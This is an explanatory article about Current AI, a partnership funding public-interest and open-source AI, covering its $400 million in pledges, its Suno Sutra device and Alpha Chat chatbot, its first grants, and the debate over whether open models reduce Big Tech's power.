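# Current AI's support for open-source AI tools and public infrastructure

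## What Current AI is and what it promised to fund

Current AI is a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds artificial intelligence meant to serve the public. Since 2026 it has also built some of its own. It began on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with pledges of $400 million. One of its founding aims is to support open-source AI, roughly meaning software, models and data that anyone may use and change.

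### Founder, leaders and funders

Martin Tisné founded Current AI. According to Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, he runs AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and was France's special envoy for public interest AI at the summit. He thus represented the French state while heading one of Current AI's philanthropic funders, which probably made it easier for a European government and several American foundations to fund the same organization. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a think tank that has published his work, lists him as chair of the board.

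The partnership had no permanent head for most of its first year. Current AI announced an interim committee in May 2025 and a search for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the post in January 2026. She had founded littleBits, a company that made snap-together electronic parts for children and schools, sold it in 2019, and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

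The launch release, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven "core partners": the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Google and Salesforce sell AI products, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Some later reports name DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in place of Google. A lower tier, "supporters", includes Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's downloadable models. Kahn inferred from the difference in tier that the supporters had committed less money, but the release does not list how much each participant committed.

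It is less clear which governments besides France are paying. The release lists eight other "country partners": Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The summit's closing statement announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* identifies as Current AI. A footnote in the AI Action Summit's copy of the statement names nine founding members, including India but not Switzerland. According to the release, the governments pledged to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest. That could mean money, and a news report from the launch week, *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025), counted Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria among the sources of the $400 million, but France is the only government with a published figure.

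### The $400 million and the $2.5 billion

Funders have pledged the $400 million but have paid out much less. Descriptions of the launch blur this difference. The release calls the money an "investment" and Kahn calls it an "endowment", while Lomas's *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building* refers to "pledges". "Pledges" is the safest word, because an endowment is a fund that an institution already holds and lives on, and nothing in the launch documents indicates that Current AI has one. No one expects a return on the money, either. Bdeir said of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders," in The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026).

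Current AI also set a target of $2.5 billion over five years, by early 2030. This includes the first $400 million in pledges, which left $2.1 billion to raise. In the PR Newswire version of its launch release, Current AI called the $400 million "initial" and said it aimed to raise "a total of $2.5 billion". The MacArthur Foundation, a core partner, used the same wording, though Lomas understood the $2.5 billion to be on top of the $400 million. Public figures show little growth since the launch. In July 2025 Current AI said it had the backing of "over $400 million", and a year later The Next Web still gave total commitments only as more than $400 million.

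France's own share is less certain, because the launch documents give only the joint total, in dollars. The Next Web puts the French seed money at €100 million. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted the $400 million total to €387 million. At that rate, France's share is about $103 million, or roughly a quarter of the first pledges. If France instead pledged $100 million, this estimate is about three percent too high, and its share is still about a quarter.

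These amounts are small by the industry's standards. Lomas compared them with the roughly $112 billion of private AI investment that President Emmanuel Macron had just announced for France; $400 million is less than half of one percent of that. The founders said they did not intend to compete on computing power, where most of the industry's money goes. Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, much of it held by governments, and that the new body would also back small models for particular uses. A fund of this size can afford that work, but not the training of models to rival the largest commercial ones.

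### Data, openness and accountability

The release listed three funding areas. Under "data", Current AI would widen access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. "Openness" covered open standards and tools that keep AI "accessible, adaptable, and inclusive". "Accountability" meant transparency, auditing and "public engagement", where the MacArthur Foundation's statement uses the much stronger phrase "public oversight".

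Current AI's main promise on open source is that it would "invest in open-source tools and infrastructure to make AI more transparent and secure". This commits the partnership to spending on tools and infrastructure, but it is unclear whether those include whole models. The promise comes with no specified share of the $400 million and no definition of "open-source". It also rests on the assumption that openness makes AI more secure, which is disputed.

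The summit statement had been broader. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the new platform was to support "digital public goods" in areas including data, openness, audit, model development, computing power and talent. The last three did not become funding areas of their own, although Macron still spoke in the release of giving partners access to computing power.

*Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay Tisné wrote for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques a year after the launch, explains why tools and infrastructure need charitable money even though large companies already pay for so much open-source software. He argues that the biggest corporate users pay for the top tier of open-source projects, while volunteers maintain most of the components beneath it, on which everything else depends. He names ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools, as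 one of few exceptions. The essay gives no figures for the shortfall, so this is an informed judgment, but it explains why the launch promise stressed the unglamorous parts.

### Model weights as a public good

Kahn's report described the new body as dedicated to AI "public goods". Economists use the term narrowly, for things such as street lighting that one person can use without leaving less for others and that no one is excluded from using.

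Model weights can meet one of the two conditions without the other. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to what a user types. They are stored as a large file. If a clinic in Nairobi copies the file, a school in Lima can still copy it, and neither gets a worse model. That is true of any model's weights, even those a company guards most closely. Whether anyone is excluded depends on the owner. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and sells answers excludes everyone who cannot pay and anyone it prefers not to serve. If it posts the file under a licence open to all, it no longer excludes anyone, and it would struggle to do so again once enough people have copies. Exclusion is partial if the licence forbids certain uses or users.

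Running the model occupies a chip for each answer, and a busy chip cannot serve anyone else. Computing power is therefore an ordinary private good, and somebody has to keep paying for it. The Next Web reports that Bdeir hopes for a public alternative that is "available to anyone, for free", like the World Wide Web. Besides free weights, that requires either an ongoing subsidy for computing or models small enough to run on equipment people already own.

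The usual case for public or charitable funding follows from the same definition. A producer that cannot exclude anyone cannot easily charge, so the market tends to supply too little unless the producer gains in some other way. Datasets fit the definition less neatly. Tisné argues in the essay that research towards a cure for breast cancer will need records of how patients fared under treatment, and that patients will supply them only if they trust that no insurer, lender or employer can use the information against them. One researcher's use of such records leaves them intact for the next, but the safeguards are there to keep most people out. Some of what Current AI promised under "data" is therefore in the public interest without being a public good.

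### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, Tisné's two examples of the model layer, are closed. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, even if the maker doesn't publish the training data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or the recipe for rebuilding it.

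Anyone with a model's open weights can run it without an internet connection, retrain it for a new purpose and share the result, but the weights don't provide a way to look up where the model's behavior came from. In *Open Source Is Mischief*, an interview edited by Graham, Bdeir describes asking an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan. The picture showed orange hummus, tiny portions and nothing to drink, although people come to an iftar after a day without food or water. She then spent most of a day trying to find out which images the system had been trained on. The weights would have been little help, because her question was about the training data.

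Makers of open models seldom publish that part. An analysis of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none shipped the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. The finding is more credible because Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has no obvious motive to make these releases look less open than they are. The result holds under the Initiative's separate definition for AI, adopted in 2024, which contains the data requirement. The ten points that Mozilla prints beside the count come from the Initiative's older definition for ordinary software, which does not mention data.

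The count of sixteen also covers only notable releases. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code. Fully open models are rare among the releases that attract attention, but they exist, and public money has paid for at least one. Mozilla uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise.

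Current AI did not specify in its launch release how open a model must be. Tisné's essay defines openness by models that are "freely available to use, study, modify and share", and counts open data among the ingredients. On a strict reading, none of the sixteen would meet that definition. If Current AI holds to it, it must build on the few fully open models or pay for new ones. If open weights are enough, it has plenty of models to choose from, most of them free, and would contribute the tools and data around them.

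### Fund, Build, Bridge

Under Bdeir, the partnership has described its work differently. In the interview Graham edited, she said its mission is to assemble and coordinate an AI stack that serves the public interest at every layer, including hardware and applications. The stack is the set of layers an AI product needs: chips, computing power, data, a model, safety tools and the application people see. A few companies and regions dominate nearly all of these layers, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Toward public interest AI*. Current AI plans to build an open alternative piece by piece.

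The strategy is called Fund, Build, Bridge. "Fund" is a programme of grants to people who make technology in the public interest. In "Build", Current AI gradually puts the stack together itself, working with outside developers, companies and governments. "Bridge" is spending on the networks and communities that already do such work, so that separate projects add up to what Bdeir calls a movement.

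Bdeir does not say how the three areas of 2025 fit into this scheme. They do not match it one to one, because data, openness and accountability are subjects, while funding, building and bridging are ways of working. Openness seems to have gained most from the change. It was one of three areas in 2025, but Bdeir describes it as a property of the whole stack, which makes it a condition on what Current AI builds as well as a cause it funds. Openness now also partly covers accountability. Bdeir argues that police forces, immigration offices and armies already use AI systems, that these systems make mistakes, and that outsiders cannot examine the mistakes if the systems are closed.

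Current AI has also changed the case it makes to governments. In its launch release, it presented openness as a route to transparency and security. Bdeir now says that "we can't sell openness for its safety values on its own" and that governments are persuaded by resilience, as many worry that a political decision in Washington could disrupt the American technology they rely on. Tisné makes the same case at greater length in his essay. He argues that no country except the United States and China can hope to control every layer, so the rest would do better to share an open stack and adapt it than to attempt national copies.

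Building its own products is Current AI's largest departure from the original plan, in which Kahn described a foundation that would make grants. An organization that does both has to divide its money and staff between its own projects and other people's. It also has to find users for its products, which a grant-maker can leave to its grantees. By July 2026 Current AI had started on both, with a first round of grants, a pocket-sized offline device for Indian languages and an open-source chatbot.

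## What Current AI has built and paid for

Current AI showed its first product, Suno Sutra, in February 2026, a year after the organization's launch. Suno Sutra is a handheld device that answers spoken questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI made its first grants in June 2026 and introduced Alpha Chat in July. Alpha Chat is a chatbot assembled from open-source parts that other organizations supplied.

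### How Suno Sutra answers a question

Current AI built the device with Bhashini, the Indian government's speech and translation project, and demonstrated it on 20 February at the India AI Impact Summit. Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI* describes a small black prototype with a microphone, a camera and a screen. Andrew Tergis, who led the engineering for Current AI, hopes that anyone will be able to write applications for the device and load their own models onto it. The device's main application is for people with impaired sight, who press a button, ask about their surroundings and hear an answer in their own language.

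Tergis described the steps on stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). If a user asks in Hindi, "What do you see in front of me?", the camera takes a photo and a speech recognition model turns the recording into Hindi text. A translation model turns that text into English. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses the English question and the photo to generate an answer in English. The same translation model turns the answer into Hindi, and a speech model reads it aloud.

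All four run on a Jetson, a compact computer board that Nvidia makes for robots and other devices, though Tergis said the software could run on other boards. The photo and the recording never leave the device, which protects the user's privacy and lets the device work in a village with no signal.

Each model in the chain works on the output of the one before it, so if speech recognition gets a word wrong, the translation will be wrong too, and the language model will answer the wrong question. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps preserved the meaning 95% of the time and errors were independent, only about 77% of questions would get through all five intact. Good results for each model separately would therefore not establish that the whole device works well.

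The detour through English also matters because, as Bdeir told Rest of World, Current AI has widened its goal from linguistic diversity to preserving culture. Suno Sutra speaks to users in their own language, but its answers come from a model working in English and depend on what that model's training data contained about Indian crops or customs. In a story from the same session, tribal women in the Indian state of Jharkhand were labelling data for an AI system, and one of them knew from local tradition that an insect was good for plants, not harmful. A model trained on data that labelled the insect harmful would give the wrong answer even if the translation were perfect.

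### Five weeks, and a claim about accuracy

Bdeir said the team built the prototype in six weeks, "maybe closer to five". The team spent that time designing the device and fitting existing models into it. Bhashini's earlier work made that possible. It began in 2023 and had about 250 models by the time Bdeir joined Current AI in January 2026. Many Indian languages had too little digital text to train on, so Bhashini sent people out with translators to create more. According to Digital Watch, its systems now handle 15 million requests a day on 200 graphics processors.

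Fitting them in required quantization, which stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Cutting weights from 16 bits, a common size, to four shrinks the model to a quarter of its size but makes every weight less precise. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, acknowledged that this usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but said his team had reached a point where "there is no hit on the accuracy".

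He gave no figures, and Rest of World repeated the claim without any. A small loss is plausible, since mild quantization often does little damage, but no loss at all across four models and 22 languages is a much stronger claim. To support it, Bhashini would need to publish error rates before and after compression for each language, because good results in Hindi could hide poor ones in a language with far less training data.

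In the demonstration, the device correctly said that the table held Twix, Milky Way and KitKat wrappers, but Tergis had asked in English, so the answer didn't test the translation model. Rest of World reports that the presenters also got detailed answers in Hindi. A few good answers on stage show only that the prototype runs, which is about all one can expect after five weeks.

### The designs and the VYOMA challenge

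Bdeir presented Suno Sutra as a model for future partnerships, in which Current AI and a partner build something together and "release it as a public good". For a device, that has to mean releasing the designs and software, because only one person at a time can hold the device itself. In February the partners planned to put the full designs and building instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By July The Next Web described the device as "open-sourced", but it did not link to the files or name a licence. The partners have therefore probably released something, but whether a small manufacturer may copy and sell the device depends on the licence.

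They have also tried to find people to build on it. On 2 June 2026, Bhashini, Current AI and Kalpa Impact, which had arranged the collaboration, opened the VYOMA Innovation Challenge. The challenge is for open-source, voice-first applications in Indian languages that work offline, in fields such as farming, health and education. Anyone from students to established companies may apply. Twenty shortlisted teams receive developer kits and mentoring, and finalists show their prototypes to a jury, according to the government announcement carried by The Tribune as *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*.

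The winners share up to 8 million rupees, which is less than $100,000. Bhashini committed $110,000 to the challenge at the February session, so the Indian side appears to be paying for much of it. The chance of deployment by central and state government departments may be more valuable than the money. Current AI has no sales network in India, and a government department could get a useful application to far more people than a winning team could alone.

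The organizers also invite entrants to make the device smaller and more efficient and to adapt it to field conditions. This suggests they don't think the current hardware is ready for wide use.

### Alpha Chat

Alpha Chat is part of a larger project called AI Potluck. The project's goal, according to its *AI built and owned by the public*, is an easy-to-use AI product made entirely from open-source components. Current AI has given the project 12 months. It launched Alpha Chat, the project's first milestone, in Geneva in July 2026 after seven weeks of work.

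Ten organizations contributed, according to The Next Web, which names Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab. It lists a model, safety tools and computing power among the contributions but does not say which organization provided each. The model came from Switzerland. The identity of the computing power's supplier matters because that organization can stop donating it.

Current AI's chatbot, Alpha Chat, is built on Apertus, a foundation model that the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL) helped make. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and lets them delete all their data with one click. Another view lists each tool the system uses during a conversation, so users can see more of how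 it arrived at an answer.

These features address real complaints about commercial chatbots, but users have to take some of them on trust. Someone who presses "delete" can't see what happens on the server. Programmers can check the published code to see what the button is supposed to do, but only an audit could confirm that the server runs the same code and keeps no copies. EPFL stresses that it neither operates Alpha Chat nor manages its users' data. Current AI and its project partners do both, so an audit would have to examine them.

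AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* introduces a version 0.2, a number that programmers normally give to early, experimental software. The Next Web reports that Current AI has agreed to build a shared open stack with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that was among its supporters at the launch. The stack is meant for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models do not serve. The report gives no budget or timetable.

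### Why Current AI chose Apertus

The launch documents did not specify whether Current AI would require fully open models or accept open weights. For Alpha Chat, it chose Apertus, a fully open model developed by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Apertus is the Swiss national model that Mozilla praised. EPFL's *Apertus* lists the model's weights, data, architecture and training recipes as open.

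Open training data would help with a search like Bdeir's for the pictures behind her iftar flyer. If Apertus described the meal just as badly in words, a researcher could search its training data for text about iftar. The search would take skill and a lot of storage, and it would not prove that a particular document caused a particular sentence.

According to EPFL, Current AI picked Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models on data provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. EPFL does not say who carried out the evaluation or which models Apertus beat, and it has an interest in the result because it helped make Apertus. The listed criteria do not include general ability, such as reasoning or programming. An organization that cared only about answer quality might well have chosen another model, so Alpha Chat is partly a test of how much quality users will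 give up for openness.

*Build on Apertus*, Hack Apertus' page for programmers in a series of Swiss hackathons, says the makers trained the model on more than 1,800 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. This doesn't mean that the model can hold a conversation in all of them. An earlier EPFL announcement, Meyer and Anchisi's *A language model built for the public good*, made this mistake by crediting the planned model with "fluency" in over 1,000 languages. Its editors later changed the word to "capability".

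Alpha Chat probably started on the first generation of Apertus, which its makers released on 2 September 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, when Alpha Chat was already running. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and can also handle more than text, use tools, and take in much longer documents. Alpha Chat's display of tools is only weak evidence that Current AI had early access to 1.5, because an application can also run tools itself, outside the model.

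To download the 1.5 weights, users need a Hugging Face account and must accept the makers' conditions. Few people will find this a serious obstacle, but it makes the weights slightly less open than a file anyone can copy anonymously.

### The first grants

In June 2026 Current AI gave $3.2 million to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, an average of $800,000 each. The money is for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside Amazon territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The Next Web does not name the organizations or report how much each received.

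The Masakhane Research Foundation in Kilifi, Kenya, is the likeliest recipient of the African-language money. Its languages hub opened a grant programme in January 2026 for datasets in 50 African languages, according to the news site iAfrica. If Masakhane is the recipient, Current AI joined a field that already had larger funders. iAfrica names Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation, the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a 40-month grant for African language models and tools worth $4,998,785, about one and a half times Current AI's entire first round.

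The first round of grants was small. Sixteen months after the launch, the $3.2 million is 0.8 percent of the $400 million committed. Current AI has spent more than this in total, because the figure excludes salaries and the cost of Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat. Grantees may have received less so far if Current AI pays in instalments. Much of the delay is because Current AI had no permanent chief executive until January 2026.

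Bdeir rejects judging the round by its size. "Scale is not always the measure," she told The Next Web, and called that way of thinking "the Big Tech paradigm". She has a point about the projects themselves, since a speech dataset can be worth having even if only 20,000 people speak the language. But at the session in February she had argued that the dominant companies are so large that a meaningful alternative needs equally ambitious collaboration. Current AI is still trying to raise $2.5 billion, so it should expect questions about how fast it spends the money.

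It is unclear how an organization can apply for a grant from Current AI. Granted AI, a service that lists funding opportunities, found no open calls for 2026 on Current AI's website and no grant sizes, eligibility rules or deadlines. It advises applicants to treat the money as "relationship-driven funding". Many foundations choose grantees directly, which is quicker for a small staff, but this favours groups that already know the funder and fits poorly with Current AI's promises of transparency. VYOMA is more open because anyone can apply.

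### Paying for data that communities keep closed

One of the June grants pays for tools designed to keep data from leaving, which at first seems odd for a funder of openness.

The first argument for it is about consent. Bdeir says that large companies build multilingual models to expand their markets, "regardless of consent or context". She points out that missionaries' Bible translations in some Indigenous languages became training data before the speakers had agreed to anything. Many people in the Amazon share this worry. At a Brazilian seminar whose proceedings the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) published, a speaker named Baniwa warned of a new "digital extractivism", in which AI systems use ancestral knowledge stored on large companies' platforms, without the consent of the peoples it came from.

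A community that publishes its recordings under an open licence can't choose who uses them. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software rules out discrimination against any person, group or field of endeavor, and the usual open licences for data work in much the same way. A village that wants its school to use its stories, but doesn't want a software company to use them, therefore can't use an open licence. If it does publish under one, it can't easily reverse the decision. The company would probably also gain more than the school, since it has the computing power to train on the material, so unconditional openness could strengthen the firms that Current AI wants to offer an alternative to.

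Other supporters of open AI have come to similar conclusions. Mozilla begins its report on open-source AI with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Atmos' *Indigenous Groups Are Safeguarding Culture With Their Own ChatGPT* describes a separate project, a chatbot called Tainá. Members of Indigenous communities send it recordings, pictures and videos about basketry, plants and animals, as well as stories, some of which only elders remember. The data is stored on local equipment instead of in the cloud, and the community decides which parts to share.

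The approach has drawbacks. Data that stay in the territory cannot improve Apertus or any other shared model, so speakers of the same language elsewhere benefit less from them. Outside researchers can't check the data for errors. Someone also has to decide on the community's behalf, and its members may disagree about what is sacred, what is merely useful, and who should be paid. Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully settled who owns the data, but she argues that they have at least made the question part of their projects, while the large companies skipped it.

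Not every dataset needs this protection. Masakhane's languages hub supports open-source datasets, according to the listings site fundsforNGOs, and recordings of people reading everyday sentences carry less risk than recordings of a ritual known to a few elders. Current AI can reasonably pay for both open and protected datasets. Its position is strongest where the tools are open even though the data are not, because another community could then copy the software and add its own material. The Next Web does not report whether the Amazon grant requires the tools to be open.

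## Does open AI weaken the hold of a few firms?

Current AI pays for open tools and datasets because its leaders want people outside the largest companies to have more control over AI. Open models have made AI cheaper and easier to change. People disagree about whether they also take power away from the companies that own the chips, data centres and routes to users. Some of the sharpest critics of that idea dislike those companies as much as Current AI's leaders do.

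### Bdeir's case for openness

In the interview that Graham edited, Bdeir argues that technology should be designed with everyone in mind because it governs so much of life, including how people speak, travel and learn. Most people will never work for a big Silicon Valley company, she says, but openness lets them take part from wherever they are.

This argument is most convincing for organizations with some technical skill. A farmer will probably never retrain a model, but a university in her region can retrain one for her if the weights are open. In O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, however, the engineer Addy Osmani says that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights". His colleagues instead rewrite the instructions, tools and memory files around the model. If that is typical of programmers, Current AI is right to fund tools as well as models.

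Bdeir also argues that AI exists because of decades of open-source work, and that closing off the results is "wrong on so many levels" and abandons the method that produced the progress. Her objection about unfairness is moral rather than legal, because many open-source licences let companies build closed products on shared code. Her claim about progress is harder to defend, because secrecy may slow everyone else's research but has not stalled the companies that practise it. The top four models in the September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces were all closed.

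Her argument that openness protects governments' sovereignty from decisions made in Washington is more concrete. If a ministry keeps a model's weights on its own machines, nobody abroad can switch the model off. But this protects only the model. A ministry that runs open weights on an American cloud service can still lose access to the service, and a ban on chip exports would leave a ministry with only the chips it already owns.

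In June 2025, before she joined Current AI, Bdeir made a separate case for open hardware in *Why AI hardware needs to be open*. OpenAI had just bought Io, the device company of former Apple designer Jony Ive, and Bdeir warned that a handful of people were again designing the future in secret and selling it as a sealed device. "We wait for updates. We adapt to features," she wrote. A longer extract in Make Things' *Revenge of the Makers* calls the physical form of AI "the next battlefield".

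The worry is that lock-in begins when someone buys a device. The maker of a sealed product decides which model it uses, where the recordings go and which applications will run, so a free model is useless to an owner who cannot install it. This is why Suno Sutra's designers want owners to load their own models.

### The objection from chips, clouds and distribution

In *Open Source*, Meredith Whittaker (2026), president of the messaging service Signal, rejects the idea that open AI models break up concentrated power. Open-source software arguably did so, she says, but AI needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure even when the model is open. The dominant companies also have distribution networks, economies of scale and the power to define tools and standards. She uses the term "narrative arbitrage" for borrowing open source's good reputation for AI. She accepts that open models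 are useful, and Signal uses a small one to find faces in photos so that users can blur them.

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) made this argument before the current generation of models, pointing out in *Open for Business* that AI relies on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

Those companies can also gain from openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, warn that technology giants can use it to entrench their power. A company that gives away a model draws outside developers to its tools and formats, which they improve at no cost to the company. A company that sells computing power gains even when the free model is someone else's. When Apertus came out, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, helped the nonprofit Public AI offer it to the public. AWS itself says that organizations want to try a new model before "committing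 to their own hosting" on services such as Amazon's. A model built by Swiss public institutions can therefore bring Amazon paying customers.

Android, an earlier example, shows that a firm can keep its hold on a technology whose code is open. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, lists Android among the successes of open source. Its core code is open, but Google controls the app store and services that most Android phones outside China rely on. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google for using Android to protect its search engine.

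The essay still supports openness, as "a tool, not a cure". It recommends that governments and funders pay for shared computing power and attach conditions, such as open licences, to their funding. It also calls for much tougher antitrust enforcement. Current AI can set conditions on its grants and perhaps buy a little computing power, but it has no authority over competition law.

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, offers the best reply to Whittaker. He thinks a market stays open as long as customers can easily swap one component for another, whoever owns them. In the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft both tried to control the web by building every feature into their own products. The open-source Apache web server beat both because anyone could extend it. But O'Reilly also credits open source with letting Google and Amazon grow free of Microsoft's dominance. Both are now among the companies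 that open AI is supposed to restrain, so open source can help break one concentration of power without preventing the next.

### Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat, layer by layer

A product can be open at one layer and closed at another. Current AI's two products are open in different places.

| Layer | Suno Sutra | Alpha Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's Jetson board | Whatever the host uses |
| Computing power | The device itself, so the owner controls it | One of ten contributors; The Next Web does not say which |
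| Model | Speech and translation models from Bhashini, a government project, plus a language model | Apertus, fully open, from Swiss public institutions |
| Data | Partly text that Bhashini paid people to create | Apertus's published training data |
| Application | Open to anyone's programs | Open source |

Suno Sutra gives its owner the most independence in daily use, because no cloud company can charge for an answer or refuse to give one. The prototype also weakens Whittaker's point that large language models are too big to run on a device. It ran one the same month her interview appeared, although on a board made for robots and not on a phone.

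The dependence on large companies arises earlier, in model development. AI4Bharat, a research group that works with Bhashini, trains models on an Indian public supercomputer, but it also thanks Microsoft, Google and Nvidia for computing credits and research grants. It is unclear whether Suno Sutra uses any of AI4Bharat's models, but a government language programme evidently still relies partly on corporate computing.

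Suno Sutra also has a commercial rival in Sarvam, an Indian company that advertises offline speech and translation in more than 22 Indian languages, with versions for Qualcomm, Nvidia, Intel and Apple chips. By that account, Sarvam's product is less tied to Nvidia than the open prototype is. Its customers depend on Sarvam instead, and the company presents having "no separate vendor for each layer" as an advantage. Both products offer offline Hindi, so Suno Sutra's advantage is that another organization could copy the device and continue the work if Current AI lost interest, provided the licence allows it.

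Alpha Chat's model and data are more open than Suno Sutra's, but it needs someone else's computers. Public AI's separate service for Apertus gives an idea of what that involves. It runs on computing power from public and private partners, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025). In *Behind the scenes*, Jourdan (2026) describes help from AWS staff in Zurich, and Intel also contributed. Public AI said in a newsletter that "a lot of donated compute" kept the service free, and promised to keep it free "or at least extremely cheap".

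That hedge is sensible, since computing power, unlike model weights, cannot be shared without limit. If Alpha Chat became popular, its computing bill would grow with each new user, and donations that comfortably cover an experiment could run out.

Public computing is one way to avoid relying on a cloud company. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) serves Apertus alongside free models from Google, Nvidia and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Programmers use the same interface for all of them, so they can switch models by changing a name in the request. This is close to what O'Reilly recommends. The centre still depends on a chip maker, however, because its main supercomputer, Alps, runs on Nvidia chips.

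Current AI's own survey also suggests that open-source AI has little hardware. Its Open Source AI Gap Map, which Willison (2026) noted on 3 July, covers 24,626 projects and examines 421 of them closely. Of those 421, 266 are software tools, 85 are models, 50 are datasets and 20 are hardware, according to the text that beSpacific reprinted. The count alone is weak evidence, since any such list would probably include more software than hardware. O'Reilly's description of the map's infrastructure layer is stronger evidence, because it mentions software and small devices but no data centres. The map also does not compare open and closed products, so it cannot show whether open ones are gaining ground.

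### Money from Google and Salesforce

Google and Salesforce have no obvious interest in a public alternative that takes away their customers, and Google sells cloud computing as well as AI. Bdeir replies that the backers are funders, not investors. That deals with part of the problem, because funders have no shares to vote and can't demand profits. But they can decline to give again, and Current AI has about $2.1 billion left to raise, so its staff may avoid offending donors without being asked.

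The products show no sign of interference. Current AI chose Apertus for its chatbot even though Google gives away its own open-weight models, called Gemma.

What Current AI leaves out is more worrying. Its three funding areas at launch did not include computing power or competition policy, which are two of the remedies that AI Now's essay stresses and the two most likely to cost Google money. The size of the budget explains the omission of computing power, but cost is a harder way to explain the omission of competition policy. Google is a core partner, and it is hard to imagine Current AI campaigning for antitrust action against it. This limits what Current AI can do about concentration even if no funder ever interferes.

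Grants for open projects can also benefit the funders, since Google is free to train its models on any open dataset that Current AI pays for. Current AI could ease some of these suspicions by publishing how much each company gives and what influence, if any, it gets in return.

### What a public option adds to free company models

The Next Web asks whether a nonprofit can "out-build companies giving models away for market share". A nonprofit almost certainly can't do so on general ability. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that its test results were on a par with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Several Western firms released open models in one week that autumn (Capelouto, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, 2026). OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026)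 describes open models as mostly corporate. Current AI would waste its money trying to train a better general model than the ones these companies already give away.

Companies give models away for their own reasons, though, and can stop. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory "returned to open weights" in the summer of 2026, so it must have stopped releasing them at some point. Downloaded weights keep working after a company changes its mind, but they become outdated. The origin of the models matters to governments too. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open models built in China. A country that adopts them to avoid being subject to US government decisions then depends on the Chinese government to keep allowing their release. Publicly funded models are also vulnerable, because a new government can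 cut their budget.

Current AI has a clearer role where companies see no market, as with small languages, or don't want to publish what they have, as with training data. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a public option would also act as a counterbalance to corporate AI without replacing it. He compares it to roads and the postal service, and says it would guarantee access and set a standard for private services to meet. Alpha Chat's one-click deletion could become such a standard if users came to expect it elsewhere. That would require a lot of users, and Alpha Chat is too little known to put pressure on other companies.

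Others doubt that the public sector can manage this at all. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, criticizes an American proposal for assuming governments could hire AI experts cheaply, and argues that the public sector "cannot stand on its own". Current AI seems to have accepted a version of this argument. It borrows its model from universities and much of the rest from partners, which keeps costs down but makes it dependent on their goodwill.

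### What evidence would settle the question

The two sides agree that open models are useful and that a few companies control most of the computing power. They disagree about whether open models change who has power while those companies keep that control.

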